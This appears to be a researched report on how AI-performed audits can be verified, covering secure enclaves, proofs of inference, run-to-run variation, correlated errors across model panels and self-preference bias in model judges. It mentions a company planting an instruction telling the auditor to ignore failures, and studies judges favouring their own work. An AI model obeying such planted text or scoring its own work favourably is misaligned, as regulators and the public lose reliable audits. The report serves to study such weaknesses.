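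Their prototype ran a compressed copy of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model on ordinary processors, because Amazon's enclaves had no graphics processors. It handled 1.84 tokens (fragments of text) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor without an enclave, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Most of the extra cost came from the slower processors, and the enclave itself roughly doubled the price. Cai and colleagues tested a similar model on an Nvidia H100, a graphics processor with its own secure mode, which made the model only 3 to 16 percent slower, depending on the load and the measure used. Speed is therefore no longer much of an obstacle for small models. Large models are harder because, according to Schnabl and colleagues, these secure modes could not combine several graphics processors in 2025.

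Rowstron protects the records further by limiting the outsider to true-or-false questions and the auditor to four replies: "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each reply carries at most two bits of information, so a session of 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits about the files. That is far too little to reconstruct a secret design, but enough to learn whether the log contains a failed run.

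The auditor puts its reasons in a separate report, encrypted so that only the institution can read it. The regulator would therefore learn that the safety report omits failed runs, but the accused company would decide whether anyone else sees which ones. This prevents outsiders from checking the cited entries themselves. A regulator could ask for a second copy of the auditor's report, encrypted with the regulator's own key, but this would reduce the company's secrecy.

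Rowstron tried the design on 21 published computer-science papers, treating their public code as private. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes. When he gave the system a randomly chosen wrong paper, it correctly answered "no" every time when asked whether the code matched the paper and had produced its results. In Rowstron's own project, it also found that his draft described question limits that the code did not yet contain. The shutdown case involves a similar mismatch between a public account and internal files.

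The experiment did not test the security, because Rowstron simulated the enclave on a computer that lacked one. The auditor also sent its requests over the internet to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which did most of the reasoning, so even a real attestation would have covered only the auditing software and not the model. Rowstron had also not checked every answer by hand.

A company could plant an instruction in its files for the auditor to ignore failures. Rowstron's design can't stop the auditor from reading it, but the instruction becomes part of the signed exchange, so the company can't later remove it without breaking the chain.

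OpenMined describes a more general method, which doesn't require an AI auditor. The outsider writes a program using invented records in the same format as the real ones. The owner of the real records reviews the program and, if it approves, runs the program on them and releases only the answer. A company could therefore approve a program that counts all runs but reject one that counts failures. Rejected questions should also go into the witnessed log, so that the public can see what the company would not answer.

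### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof can show which model produced an output without relying on a chip manufacturer. The party running the model first publishes a digest of its weights, then produces the output along with a proof that it follows from those weights and a given prompt. Checking the proof takes much less computation than rerunning the model.

The proof turns the model's calculations into a very large set of equations and encodes them as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, so if the verifier picks one of N points at random, a false equation passes with a probability of at most d/N. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) picks points from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities and calculates an error probability of 2⁻¹⁰³ for the interactive proof, under standard assumptions. The person who runs the model can't choose convenient points,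 because the proof system derives them from digests of values that are already fixed.

Proving that a particular model produced an output takes far less time than it used to, but the time still depends heavily on the method and hardware. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) timed proofs for a small older model on an ordinary processor. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed zkLLM, a proof system from 2024. Solberg describes FlashProve, a recent system from Anthropic.

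| Model | Weights | Text covered | Time to produce the proof | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.8 billion | 16 tokens | 526 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| Llama 2 7B, with zkLLM | 7 billion | One run of the model | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
| Qwen2.5-32B, with Sable | 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | Solberg |
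| Llama 4 Maverick, with FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds on average, in batches of 24 | Solberg |

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. The shutdown log has 43 short entries and would probably fit into one request. Proving the model's reading of 40,000 messages of 100 tokens each would take almost 1,000 requests, about $63 and 25 hours on one graphics processor. Each proof would cover about 40 messages, so a claim about a pattern across all 40,000 would need further proofs that combine the results.

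Sable's proof covers a modified version of the model. Ordinary models use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results vary slightly between machines, so Sable replaces it with exact whole-number arithmetic. The modified model's most likely next token matches the original's at 86.3 percent of positions. A regulator who wants a proof therefore has to run the audit on the modified version from the start and measure that version's error rates.

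Sable's proofs reveal some information about the computation, and about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's weights, so they suit openly available models. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each proof checks only one token. It can check every token of a reply under a looser rule, but a reply would still pass if somebody had cut it short, for example by removing a finding's last sentence, about run 29.

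A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The company could in principle use one to prove that a log with a certain digest contains three failures without showing the log to anyone. A simple program can count entries marked "fail", and a proof about that program would take far less computation than a proof of a language model's inference. Proofs of inference are useful when the question calls for judgement, such as whether an engineer's message describes a failure.

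*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a spot check that requires less computation. The service commits to a digest of all the model's intermediate values, then reveals a small sample of those values. Committing to the digest takes 5.8 milliseconds, and checking the sample takes about 12 milliseconds. The method assumes that different models produce distinguishable internal values, so its guarantee is weaker than a cryptographic one.

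### Intact records can still mislead

Attestation and proofs of inference support only the claim that a particular model, given particular instructions and records, produced the finding. An auditor with a false alarm rate of 5 percent has the same rate inside an enclave. Attestation and proofs do not show that the model understood the records. They also do not show that another run would give the same result, unless the audit software removes all random choice.

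An attestation can also cover too little. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a safety filter that silently loaded only some of its rules. A digest of the filter's package would have been correct, even though most of the rules were not in force. The attestation therefore has to cover both the package and the configuration the software actually loaded from it.

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to defeat secure hardware. Some attacks infer secrets from timing or other side effects, while others interfere with the memory. An attestation identifies the version of the chip's internal software, so outsiders can reject versions with published weaknesses, but they can't screen for unpublished ones. The risk is greater if the machine is in the accused company's building, where staff have physical access to it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so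 that each party can choose which attestation to trust. But a breach of any one of those machines could then expose the confidential records.

Even perfect hardware can't make a partial record complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that when the web-checking service cut off a page at its reading limit, the page's digest could still be correct, signed, witnessed and attested, and so earn grade 3. Elsewhere in the same data, digests did detect changes that a comparison of file sizes would have missed. Of 298 pages whose digests changed between visits, 294 had kept exactly the same length.

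This is why Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to carry a declaration of scope, stating what it covers and leaves out. They keep it separate from the four grades because a record's completeness doesn't determine how hard it is to alter. A record without a declaration may support conclusions only about the part that somebody read. The audit report also gives the share of its important records that have a declaration.

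In the shutdown case, the declaration might read:

> The auditor read the exported test log to the end. The log covers every run of the emergency-shutdown test on benches A and B between 1 January and 3 March. It excludes 11 runs on bench C, because the company used that bench only to train staff.

The company could lie in such a declaration, and a digest would not reveal the lie. But the regulator would now know that bench C exists, and could ask its owner for the invoices and ask the trainees about the 11 runs.

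## Repeating the audit to see whether the finding holds

Even an attested finding may be a fluke. If the auditor in the shutdown case would call the omission deliberate in only one of 20 runs, the regulator needs to know that before relying on the one run it has seen.

There are three ways to repeat an audit. An exact replay gives the same model the same text, including the recorded result of every search, with the same random choices, and checks whether it produces the same finding word for word. Repeated runs keep the model, prompt and records but let the random choices vary. A fresh audit also changes something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the wording of the prompt, the order of the documents or the method of counting.

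| Repetition | Doubt it can remove | Doubt it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Somebody edited the finding, or a different model or prompt produced it | The finding was a fluke, which the replay has faithfully reproduced |
| Repeated runs | The finding was a fluke | The wording of the prompt or the order of the files produced it |
| Fresh audit | The finding depended on one wording, order or method | The model misreads these records however anyone asks |

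An exact replay supports the claim about what happened in the original run, while repeated runs and fresh audits test whether the finding is stable. Another developer's model might catch a misreading that all three checks miss.

### Matter of Weber

eDiscovery Today's *Judge Used Copilot to Check Expert's Work, Got 3 Different Answers* (2024) describes how a New York court repeated a chatbot's calculation in October 2024. Owen Weber claimed that Susan Weber, the trustee of a family trust, had breached her duty by keeping a property and using it for personal travel. His expert, Charles Ranson, argued that she should have sold it earlier and reinvested the money. Ranson had cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot built on a language model.

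*AI as a Valuation Helper* (Mireles, 2024) reproduces the opinion's passage on Copilot. Ranson could not recall his prompt, identify Copilot's sources or explain how it worked. The court then asked Copilot for the value of $250,000 invested in a particular Vanguard fund from the end of 2004 to the end of January 2021. Copilot gave different answers on three court computers: $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000.

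Copilot's answers differ by about 0.3 percent and imply annual returns between 8.64 and 8.66 percent. The court accepted that the variations were not large, but wrote that "the fact there are variations at all" called Copilot's reliability into question.

The court ran its own question repeatedly, but nobody could rerun Ranson's because he had not kept the prompt. The court's three answers all differed, so at least two were not correct to the cent, but three identical answers could have been wrong too. Recomputing a sum like this once is a better check than asking a chatbot many times, and *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that a calculator or a spreadsheet would have been enough.

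The court also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable, and Copilot responded with advice to consult experts. The court took this as a sign that Copilot's developers knew it needed supervision, though a model's statements about its own reliability are weak evidence.

The court would not accept the calculations without evidence that Copilot was reliable, either in general or for this task. It held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that such evidence should go through a Frye hearing, where a New York judge decides whether experts in the field generally accept a method. The differing answers did not decide the case by themselves, since the court also found Ranson unreliable on other grounds, according to Epstein Becker Green's *AI in the Courtroom*.

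### Why the same question gets different answers

The most familiar cause of varying answers is sampling, in which the model chooses each fragment of text partly at random. A user can often turn sampling off by setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always chooses the most probable fragment, but on most commercial services the answers still vary.

Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round results, and the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

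The order of addition changes because servers process many customers' requests together, in batches. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers. When a request is processed alone, the chip may split the sum between two processing units, computing (a + b) + (c + d). In a batch of four requests, there is enough work to give each unit whole requests, so the chip computes a + b + c + d in order. The model's probabilities therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service at that moment, though repeating exactly the same batch reproduces the result exactly. Thinking Machines found that the variation in ordinary use of a language model does not come from processing units finishing in an unpredictable order, which engineers often blame.

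A tiny change in the probabilities can change which token a model picks when two are almost tied. Thinking Machines asked an open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City".

Once two runs of an audit differ by a single token, the model is continuing a different text in each. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, generated answers to 350 requests one at a time and then again in varying batches. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but almost no tokens matched between the first difference and the next. In the shutdown case, the model might be almost equally likely to write "deliberate" or "unexplained"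 after "the omission appears". It may then justify whichever word it wrote.

Like batch size, the number and version of the graphics processors change a model's answers, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The paper finds the problem especially severe in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer.

A provider can also replace the weights, the serving software or a hidden system prompt without announcing it or changing the model's name. When xAI changed Grok 4's prompt to stop it from looking up Elon Musk's opinions, anyone who later repeated the original question was testing a model with different instructions. Sampling and rounding scatter the answers, but an update can shift all later answers in one direction. A regulator that repeats a March audit in June may then mistake a change in the auditor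 for evidence that the original finding was a fluke.

### What an exact replay costs

Engineers can remove the variation caused by batching. Thinking Machines rewrote the arithmetic routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman were then identical. The new routines are slower because they can't use the fastest order for each batch.

Zhao and colleagues keep most of the fast routines but fix the batch size. Their system reads each prompt alone, then generates text in batches that always have 256 places, filling empty places with dummy entries. Gond and colleagues let the model generate text at normal speed, then recompute the latest tokens in a fixed-size batch. If a token differs, the system goes back to the last matching one and continues from there. More than half of the requests never needed this correction, and requests that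 don't need repeatable answers skip the check. *EigenAI* (2026) describes another set of fixed-order routines, which gave identical outputs even when other work was running on the same processors.

| Method | What the researchers measured | Ordinary | Repeatable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of addition (Thinking Machines) | Time for 1,000 short answers | 26 seconds | 42 to 55 seconds |
| Fixed order of addition (Gond and colleagues) | Combined speed of 11 requests, one of which needed a repeatable answer | 931 tokens per second | 415 tokens per second |
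| Fixed order of addition (Zhao and colleagues) | Time to generate one token for each of 32 requests | 19.4 milliseconds | 88.4 milliseconds |
| Fixed batch size (Zhao and colleagues) | The same | 19.4 milliseconds | 32.6 milliseconds |
| Fixed-order routines (*EigenAI*) | Added delay | None | About 1.8 percent |

The *EigenAI* figure comes from its developers' tests of their own software, and the other figures come from different models and workloads, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. For most audits the overhead hardly matters. Providers batch requests to serve many customers cheaply, but a regulator with its own machine can run the shutdown audit with no other requests alongside it. This leaves most of the machine's capacity unused, but only while the auditor reads 43 log entries.

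Keeping everything else the same is harder. Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical answers only with the same weights, hardware, software and division of work among processors. They tested this on 32 prompts for each of three models, with at most eight tokens of output per prompt, which is far shorter than an audit finding. *Vosti* (2026) adds that results can still differ with fixed arithmetic if the software that schedules requests and stores earlier results passes different inputs to it. *DiFR* (2025) treats verification as simple when a checker can rerun the same model on the same setup and compare results exactly, but notes that real services use varied software and several types of processor. Anyone who wants to replay an audit in three years has to record all these details now.

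A company can misuse a system's repeatable answers. If it runs the auditor on that system 20 times with the same random choices, it will get the same clean report each time. It could publish all 20 reports, but they would count as only one observation.

### What 17 accusations in 20 runs mean

The repeat rate is the share of all possible runs in which the auditor would call the omission deliberate. If the regulator runs the auditor 20 times with different random choices and 17 runs produce that accusation, the best estimate of the repeat rate is 85 percent, with a 95 percent Wilson confidence interval of about 64 to 95 percent. With 85 accusations in 100 runs, the interval would narrow to about 77 to 91 percent.

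The share of repeated audits that reach the same finding is not the probability that the company is dishonest. If the log marks abandoned runs with a code that the model mistakes for a failure, all 20 findings may describe failures that never happened.

How much a high repeat rate should persuade the regulator depends on how the auditor's false alarms arise. Two different auditors could have produced the 67 accusations in the example of 1,000 institutions:

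- One makes random errors. Every honest institution has a 5 percent chance of an accusation in each run, and every dishonest one a 90 percent chance. If the regulator acts only when at least 10 of 20 runs accuse, it will catch practically all 20 offenders and practically no honest institutions.
- The other makes consistent errors. It misreads the records of 49 honest institutions in every run, and always misses two of the offenders. After 20 runs its precision is still 27 percent.

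Most auditors presumably make both random errors, which vary from run to run, and systematic errors, which recur on the same cases. Testers can check this by running an auditor several times on each of many honest cases and seeing whether the false alarms keep occurring on the same ones.

### Choosing which run to publish

When an auditor's errors are random, whoever controls the runs can repeat the audit until it produces the result they want. If the auditor flags a real offence in 80 percent of runs, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of ten independent runs will miss it (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A dishonest company can publish the report from that run and delete the rest.

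A clean report chosen from ten runs is weak evidence of honesty, because an honest company can almost always produce one and a dishonest company usually can too. If 2 percent of companies are dishonest and the audit wrongly flags 5 percent of honest ones, such a report lowers the probability of dishonesty only from 2 percent to 1.8 percent. A clean report from a single run, agreed in advance, would lower it to 0.4 percent.

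An accuser can rerun the audit until it produces an accusation. With a 5 percent false alarm rate, 20 independent runs on an honest institution's records produce at least one false accusation 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). A campaigner who ran the auditor 20 times on each of the 1,000 institutions and published every accusation would accuse about 629 of the 980 honest ones along with the 20 dishonest ones, so only about 3 percent of the accused would be dishonest.

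These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If the same errors recurred in every run, the company and the campaigner would have fewer different results to choose from. But results from real services can vary widely. Zhao and colleagues cite tests of commercially hosted models in which supposedly identical runs produced gaps of up to 70 percent between the best and worst scores on a task.

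If every run must be disclosed, the company gains nothing by repeating the audit until one run clears it. A clean report that would be reassuring by itself is alarming when nine other runs produced accusations. Outsiders can use the witnessed log described earlier to check whether a run is missing. Some runs should be discarded, for instance because the software crashed, but somebody has to define a crash before seeing the results. Otherwise the company can find a technical fault in every run that produces an accusation.

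### How the prompt and the model change the conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examines a similar problem in research. Social scientists increasingly use language models to label texts, for example by topic or opinion, and then run statistical tests on the labels. Across 37 labelling tasks, the choice of model and prompt could change the results of those tests. Even leading models produced wrong conclusions in a substantial fraction of cases. On some tasks, the risk of a wrong conclusion was above 50 percent even though the labels scored above 0.93 out of 1 on F1, a measure of accuracy. For comparison, drawing the conclusion at random carried a risk of 62.3 percent.

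Mostly accurate labels can still support a false conclusion because a model's mistakes are not spread evenly. For example, an auditor might label 20,000 messages from each of two engineering teams as open or evasive about test failures. None is evasive, but the auditor mislabels 1 percent of the first team's messages and, because of unfamiliar jargon, 2 percent of the second's. More than 98 percent of its labels are correct, yet it reports 200 evasive messages from the first team and 400 from the second. That difference is far too large to be chance, so the second team appears to be hiding something. Repeating the audit would show the difference every time, though a prompt that explained the jargon might remove it.

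For a fresh audit in the shutdown case, the regulator could vary the prompt, the order and the method separately, with 20 runs of each version. It should also count the factual finding separately from the charge of dishonesty. The numbers below are invented.

| Version of the audit | Runs reporting three omitted failures | Runs calling the omission deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt: "Find anything the company is concealing" | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
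| Neutral prompt: "Compare the safety report with the test log" | 20 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Neutral prompt, with the log before the safety report | 19 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Neutral prompt, with a short program to count the runs | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

With these results, the omitted failures would be a stable finding, and the regulator could confirm them by reading three log entries. The word "deliberate" would come in large part from a prompt that presupposed concealment. The interval for 6 out of 20 is about 15 to 52 percent, which doesn't overlap with the original prompt's interval of 64 to 95 percent.

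An answer that changes with the prompt may still be true, since a neutral prompt may make the model more cautious. But the regulator can no longer give much weight to the auditor's opinion about intent.

### Fixing the protocol in advance

Fresh audits also multiply the opportunities to choose. Three models, four prompts and two document orders make 24 versions, and an interested party can publish whichever one suits it. *Large Language Model Hacking* recommends that researchers register their choice of model, their prompts and their settings before they start, and that they document every combination they tried, not only the final one. The same rules would suit an AI audit. A protocol for the shutdown case might read:

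> The auditor is the model whose digest both parties recorded on 3 March. It will read the full test log and the full safety report. It will make 80 runs, 20 with each of the four attached versions of the task. The public lottery draw on 10 March supplies the random seeds. In each run, it will state separately whether the report omits any test runs and whether the records show that the report's author knew of them. If the software crashes before the auditor writes an answer, the operator will repeat that run once with the same seed and report both attempts. Nobody may add runs after seeing a result. The regulator will publish the answers from all 80 runs on 20 March.

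A random seed is the number software uses to generate its random choices. Drawing the seeds by lottery prevents a company with its own copy of the model from trying thousands in private and proposing 20 that happen to produce clean reports. The company could also test prompts in private, and logs of the official runs would not show this, so the regulator should write at least some of the prompts itself and keep them secret until the runs begin.

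A strict protocol is hard to follow in an investigation, because an auditor has to pursue leads that nobody foresaw. The AI system in the shutdown case found the discrepancy while sorting records for another purpose, and no one could have registered that search beforehand. The regulator can treat such a discovery as a lead and write the protocol before testing it. If the lead is a pattern across 40,000 messages, the regulator can let the auditor explore a random half and then test the suspected pattern on the other half. If the pattern was a coincidence that the auditor picked out from many, it will probably not reappear.

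### Keeping retired models available

Anyone who wants to replay an audit or repeat its runs needs the original model, but a dispute can last longer than the model remains available. For example, Francesca Gino's lawsuit was still open more than five years after the Data Colada bloggers reported her to Harvard. If a developer withdraws a model from its service during the dispute, neither the accused company nor the regulator can find out how often that model would have made the accusation.

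If the model is openly available, each side can keep its own copy. Otherwise, the developer has to keep the weights, the serving software, and a record of the hardware and settings. A model with 401 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 800 gigabytes and fits on a single ordinary drive. Running the model again costs more than storing it, and whoever requests the runs could pay for them.

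Keeping the model helps only the developer unless the regulator and experts for both sides can submit their own prompts and records to it. They don't need to see the weights. The developer could run the model in secure hardware and let outsiders check its digest against the one from the original audit. If the developer could itself be accused, it should deposit a copy with an independent custodian before any dispute begins, because afterwards it may have a reason to lose the weights or offer a slightly different version.

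After several years, the original processors may no longer be available. The regulator could then run the retained weights on newer ones, but rounding may differ, so an exact replay may fail even if nobody has cheated. It can still do 20 new runs and compare the number of accusations with the original 17. If 16 of the new runs produce an accusation, the difference could easily be due to chance. If only two do, the regulator should find out whether the software, settings or weights have changed before relying on either set of runs.

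## Checking an accusation with competing models

If the auditor in the shutdown case misreads the log format, it will make the same mistake in every run. The regulator could therefore give the same log to another developer's model. If that model also reports three omitted failures and calls the omission deliberate, the accusation looks stronger. How much stronger depends on correlated error, the tendency of two auditors to be wrong on the same cases.

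### How many opinions a panel of models is worth

Suppose n models judge the same cases, and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, one model's mistakes carry no information about another's. If r is 1, all the models err on exactly the same cases. A formula from survey statistics converts the panel into an equivalent number of independent opinions:

effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

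A panel of models can't be worth more than 1/r independent opinions, however many models it includes. When r is 0.5, three models are worth 1.5 opinions and a hundred are worth just under two.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation r for nine models from seven model families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. On this task r was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.18 independent opinions. When the models instead chose the better of two chatbot answers, r was 0.44 and they were worth 1.99.

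All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges. The majority vote was barely more accurate than the best single model, and on two similar sets of questions it was less accurate. Asking the models to reason step by step raised r to 0.46.

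Some of these errors are debatable, since people disagreed about many of the sentences too. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 opinions. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth four to six opinions.

Choosing models from different developers helps only to a limited extent. In Kohli's panel, the two pairs from the same developer had correlations of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gap was wider in *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge configurations to check product labels for online shops. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, and the 21 configurations were worth about 2.6 independent opinions.

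Newer models are more accurate, but they share more of their remaining mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different developers. Each model chose the better of two answers 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be.

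Small, openly available models made different mistakes from the leading models, with an average error correlation of only 0.07. Adding five of them to a panel of six leading models raised the panel's equivalent number of independent opinions from 1.9 to 3.8. This didn't always improve the verdict. On one set of questions, the majority vote was correct 93 percent of the time for the three leading models alone and 92 percent for the mixed panel. On a second set, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71 percent against 68. For a task as simple as comparing 40 runs with 43, a small model that can read the log may be a more useful second reader than a competitor's best model.

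### What a second accusation adds

In the earlier example of 1,000 institutions, 20 are dishonest, and 27 percent of the auditor's accusations are correct. Now suppose a second, equally accurate model examines all 1,000, and the regulator considers only the institutions that both models accuse. If each model errs with probability p, both err on the same case with probability

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

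For honest institutions, p is the false alarm rate of 5 percent. If the two models' errors are independent, both models accuse 0.25 percent of the 980 honest institutions, or two or three. If r is 0.44, both accuse 2.34 percent, or about 23.

| Correlation of errors | True joint accusations | False joint accusations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent errors) | 16.2 | 2.5 | 87% |
| 0.07 (a leading model and a small open one) | 16.3 | 5.7 | 74% |
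| 0.44 (Kohli's panel, judging chatbot answers) | 17.0 | 22.9 | 43% |
| 0.56 (the three leading models) | 17.2 | 28.5 | 38% |
| 1 (identical errors) | 18 | 49 | 27% |

The table is only an illustration. Its correlations come from comparing chatbot answers, not from audits, and the calculation applies the same r to misses and false alarms. It also assumes that the small open model is as accurate as the leading one, which it probably isn't. Still, correlation makes a large difference in the table. At a correlation of 0.44, the second accusation roughly doubles the odds of dishonesty, whereas an independent one would multiply them by 18.

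Correlation between the models doesn't make their disagreement less informative. If one model accuses an institution and the other doesn't, the probability of dishonesty is 3.7 percent for every r below 1, because correlation makes split verdicts rarer in the same proportion for honest and dishonest institutions. A regulator with one accusation may therefore learn more from a second model that disagrees than from one that agrees.

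Correlated errors also weaken the evidence from two clean reports. One clean report lowers the probability of dishonesty to 0.2 percent. A second would lower it to 0.02 percent if the models' errors were independent, but at a correlation of 0.44 the probability falls only to 0.11 percent.

To estimate r for auditors, testers can run both models on cases with known answers. Kohli's estimates settled after about 200 items, but his models were wrong on about a third of them. An auditor with a 5 percent false alarm rate would make only about ten false accusations in 200 honest cases, so testers would need around 1,300 to see as many errors as Kohli did.

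Correlation also affects comparisons between companies. Suppose ten models each judge 100 pairs of documents to decide which of two companies writes more misleading reports. That gives 1,000 votes on only 100 cases. Hossain and colleagues analysed samples of this size from one of their tests. They found a significant difference in 79 percent of the samples when they treated every vote as independent, but in 52 percent when they counted each pair once.

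### Failures that come from shared components

Engineers encountered the same problem in safety equipment long before language models existed. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment in which 27 versions of a program, written independently to one specification, failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. They use a model from reliability engineering that separates failures with a common cause from other failures.

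Let γ be the probability that a shared component makes every reviewer miss a fault, and q the probability that a reviewer misses it for some other reason. Then k reviewers all miss the fault with probability

γ + (1 − γ) × qᵏ

Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that one reviewer misses 10 percent of faults and take r as 0.44, the value at which nine judges are worth two independent opinions. This gives a γ of 4.6 percent, so even nine reviewers together would miss at least that share of faults.

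That floor is an upper bound, because the same correlation could arise without any shared component if some faults are harder to see than others. In one such model, which fits the same figures for one and two reviewers, nine reviewers together miss 0.94 percent of faults, and that share keeps falling as more join. Comparing pairs of reviewers can't distinguish the two explanations, so researchers would have to test panels of three or more.

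In the shutdown case, two competing models may share a search tool. If it returns only the first hundred lines when they search the log, both will miss whatever comes later. An auditor may also share a weakness with the system that produced the company's documents. If a language model drafted the safety report and dropped the failed runs because it misunderstood a code, an auditor from the same family might make the same mistake. A short program that counts entries marked "fail" doesn't use a language model, although its programmer may have misunderstood the code too.

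Ghanem and Al-Bander's grading has three axes: shared components, control over the auditor, and the security of its evidence. The lowest evidence grade is the AI system's own account, and the highest is attested records.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor shares with the system it audits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The audited party itself | The same model, prompts, tools and hosting |
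| 1 | Another team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, safety filters or hosting, with a different version of the model |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | At most a cloud service |
| 3 | A third party that somebody else appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No trained component. Fixed checks that anyone can rerun support the models, and the data arrive by a separate route |

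If a developer won't disclose which components its system uses, the second axis can't score above 1. The audit's overall grade is its lowest score on any axis, because someone who wants an undeserved clean report will target the weakest point.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated how likely an audit is to catch and report a fault that the audited system missed, to see how useful the grades might be. They considered four kinds of fault in a purchasing system. The worst case is the kind the audit is least likely to report.

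| | External firm using the institution's model family | Internal team using different models and fixed checks |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the auditor | 2 | 1 |
| Shared components | 0 | 3 |
| Evidence | 2 (witnessed log) | 3 (attested records) |
| Chance of catching the fault, worst case | 9.9% | 85.9% |
| Chance of reporting it once caught | 90% | 60% |
| Worst-case detection | 8.9% | 51.6% |

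Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed the parameters behind these percentages rather than measuring them on real audits. For example, they assumed that 90 percent of the misses by an auditor from the same model family have a common cause. Under a less generous assumption about the internal team's models, the team's worst-case detection rate falls from 51.6 to 30.6 percent, still well above the external firm's 8.9 percent. Hiring an outside auditor may therefore achieve little if it uses the same model.

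The comparison is less reassuring when the accusation is dishonesty. A company that hides three failures already knows about them, and its internal team may face pressure to keep quiet. The internal team stays ahead of the external firm only if it reports at least 10 percent of what it catches. Sixty percent may be realistic for a duplicate invoice, but it seems optimistic for an accusation against the team's own directors. The calculation also leaves out false accusations, so an auditor that accused everyone would get a perfect score.

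The lowest-score rule also has limits. It gives the internal team an overall grade of 1, yet in the calculation the team outperforms an audit graded 2 on every axis, which detects 45.8 percent in the worst case. Ghanem and Al-Bander checked all 64 combinations of grades and found that the rule overstated an audit's worth in 27 percent of them, compared with 92 percent for a simple average. The three separate scores are more informative than either the lowest score or the average.

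### Models that judge their own work

A model reviewing a finding may have written it, and may favour it for that reason. This bias is separate from the preference for its developer discussed earlier, because it can occur even when the finding concerns an unrelated machinery company.

A model's preference for its own answers is hard to measure because good models often deserve the high marks they give themselves. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore compared each model's judgments with the combined verdict of three other models. Larger models appeared fairer. The version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights chose its own answers 21.6 percentage points too often, compared with only 0.4 points for the version with 70 billion.

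In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models from various developers and found that more capable models were often as biased towards their own answers as less capable ones, and sometimes more biased. They used pairs of answers that two other models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. This result is less comforting than Chen and colleagues', but both can be true because Chen and colleagues mainly compared larger and smaller models from the same families. When Yang and colleagues had the models judge several qualities separately, such as accuracy and clarity, the bias fell by 31.5 percent on average.

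A model's bias toward its own work may depend more on the author's name than on the text. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style by having ten models each pick 20 story elements from the same 200 sentences. The models then scored one another's selections without knowing who had made them. They showed no preference for their own selections after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the harshness of each judge, and excluded two judges that put at least 81 percent of their ratings on two adjacent scores.

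The researchers then added labels, some of them false. A selection labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than the same selection labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made it. Claude Opus 4.7 mostly raised the scores of work labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 mostly lowered the scores of work labelled as another model's. The effect on overall scores for research proposals was smaller, and the "own" label lowered their feasibility scores.

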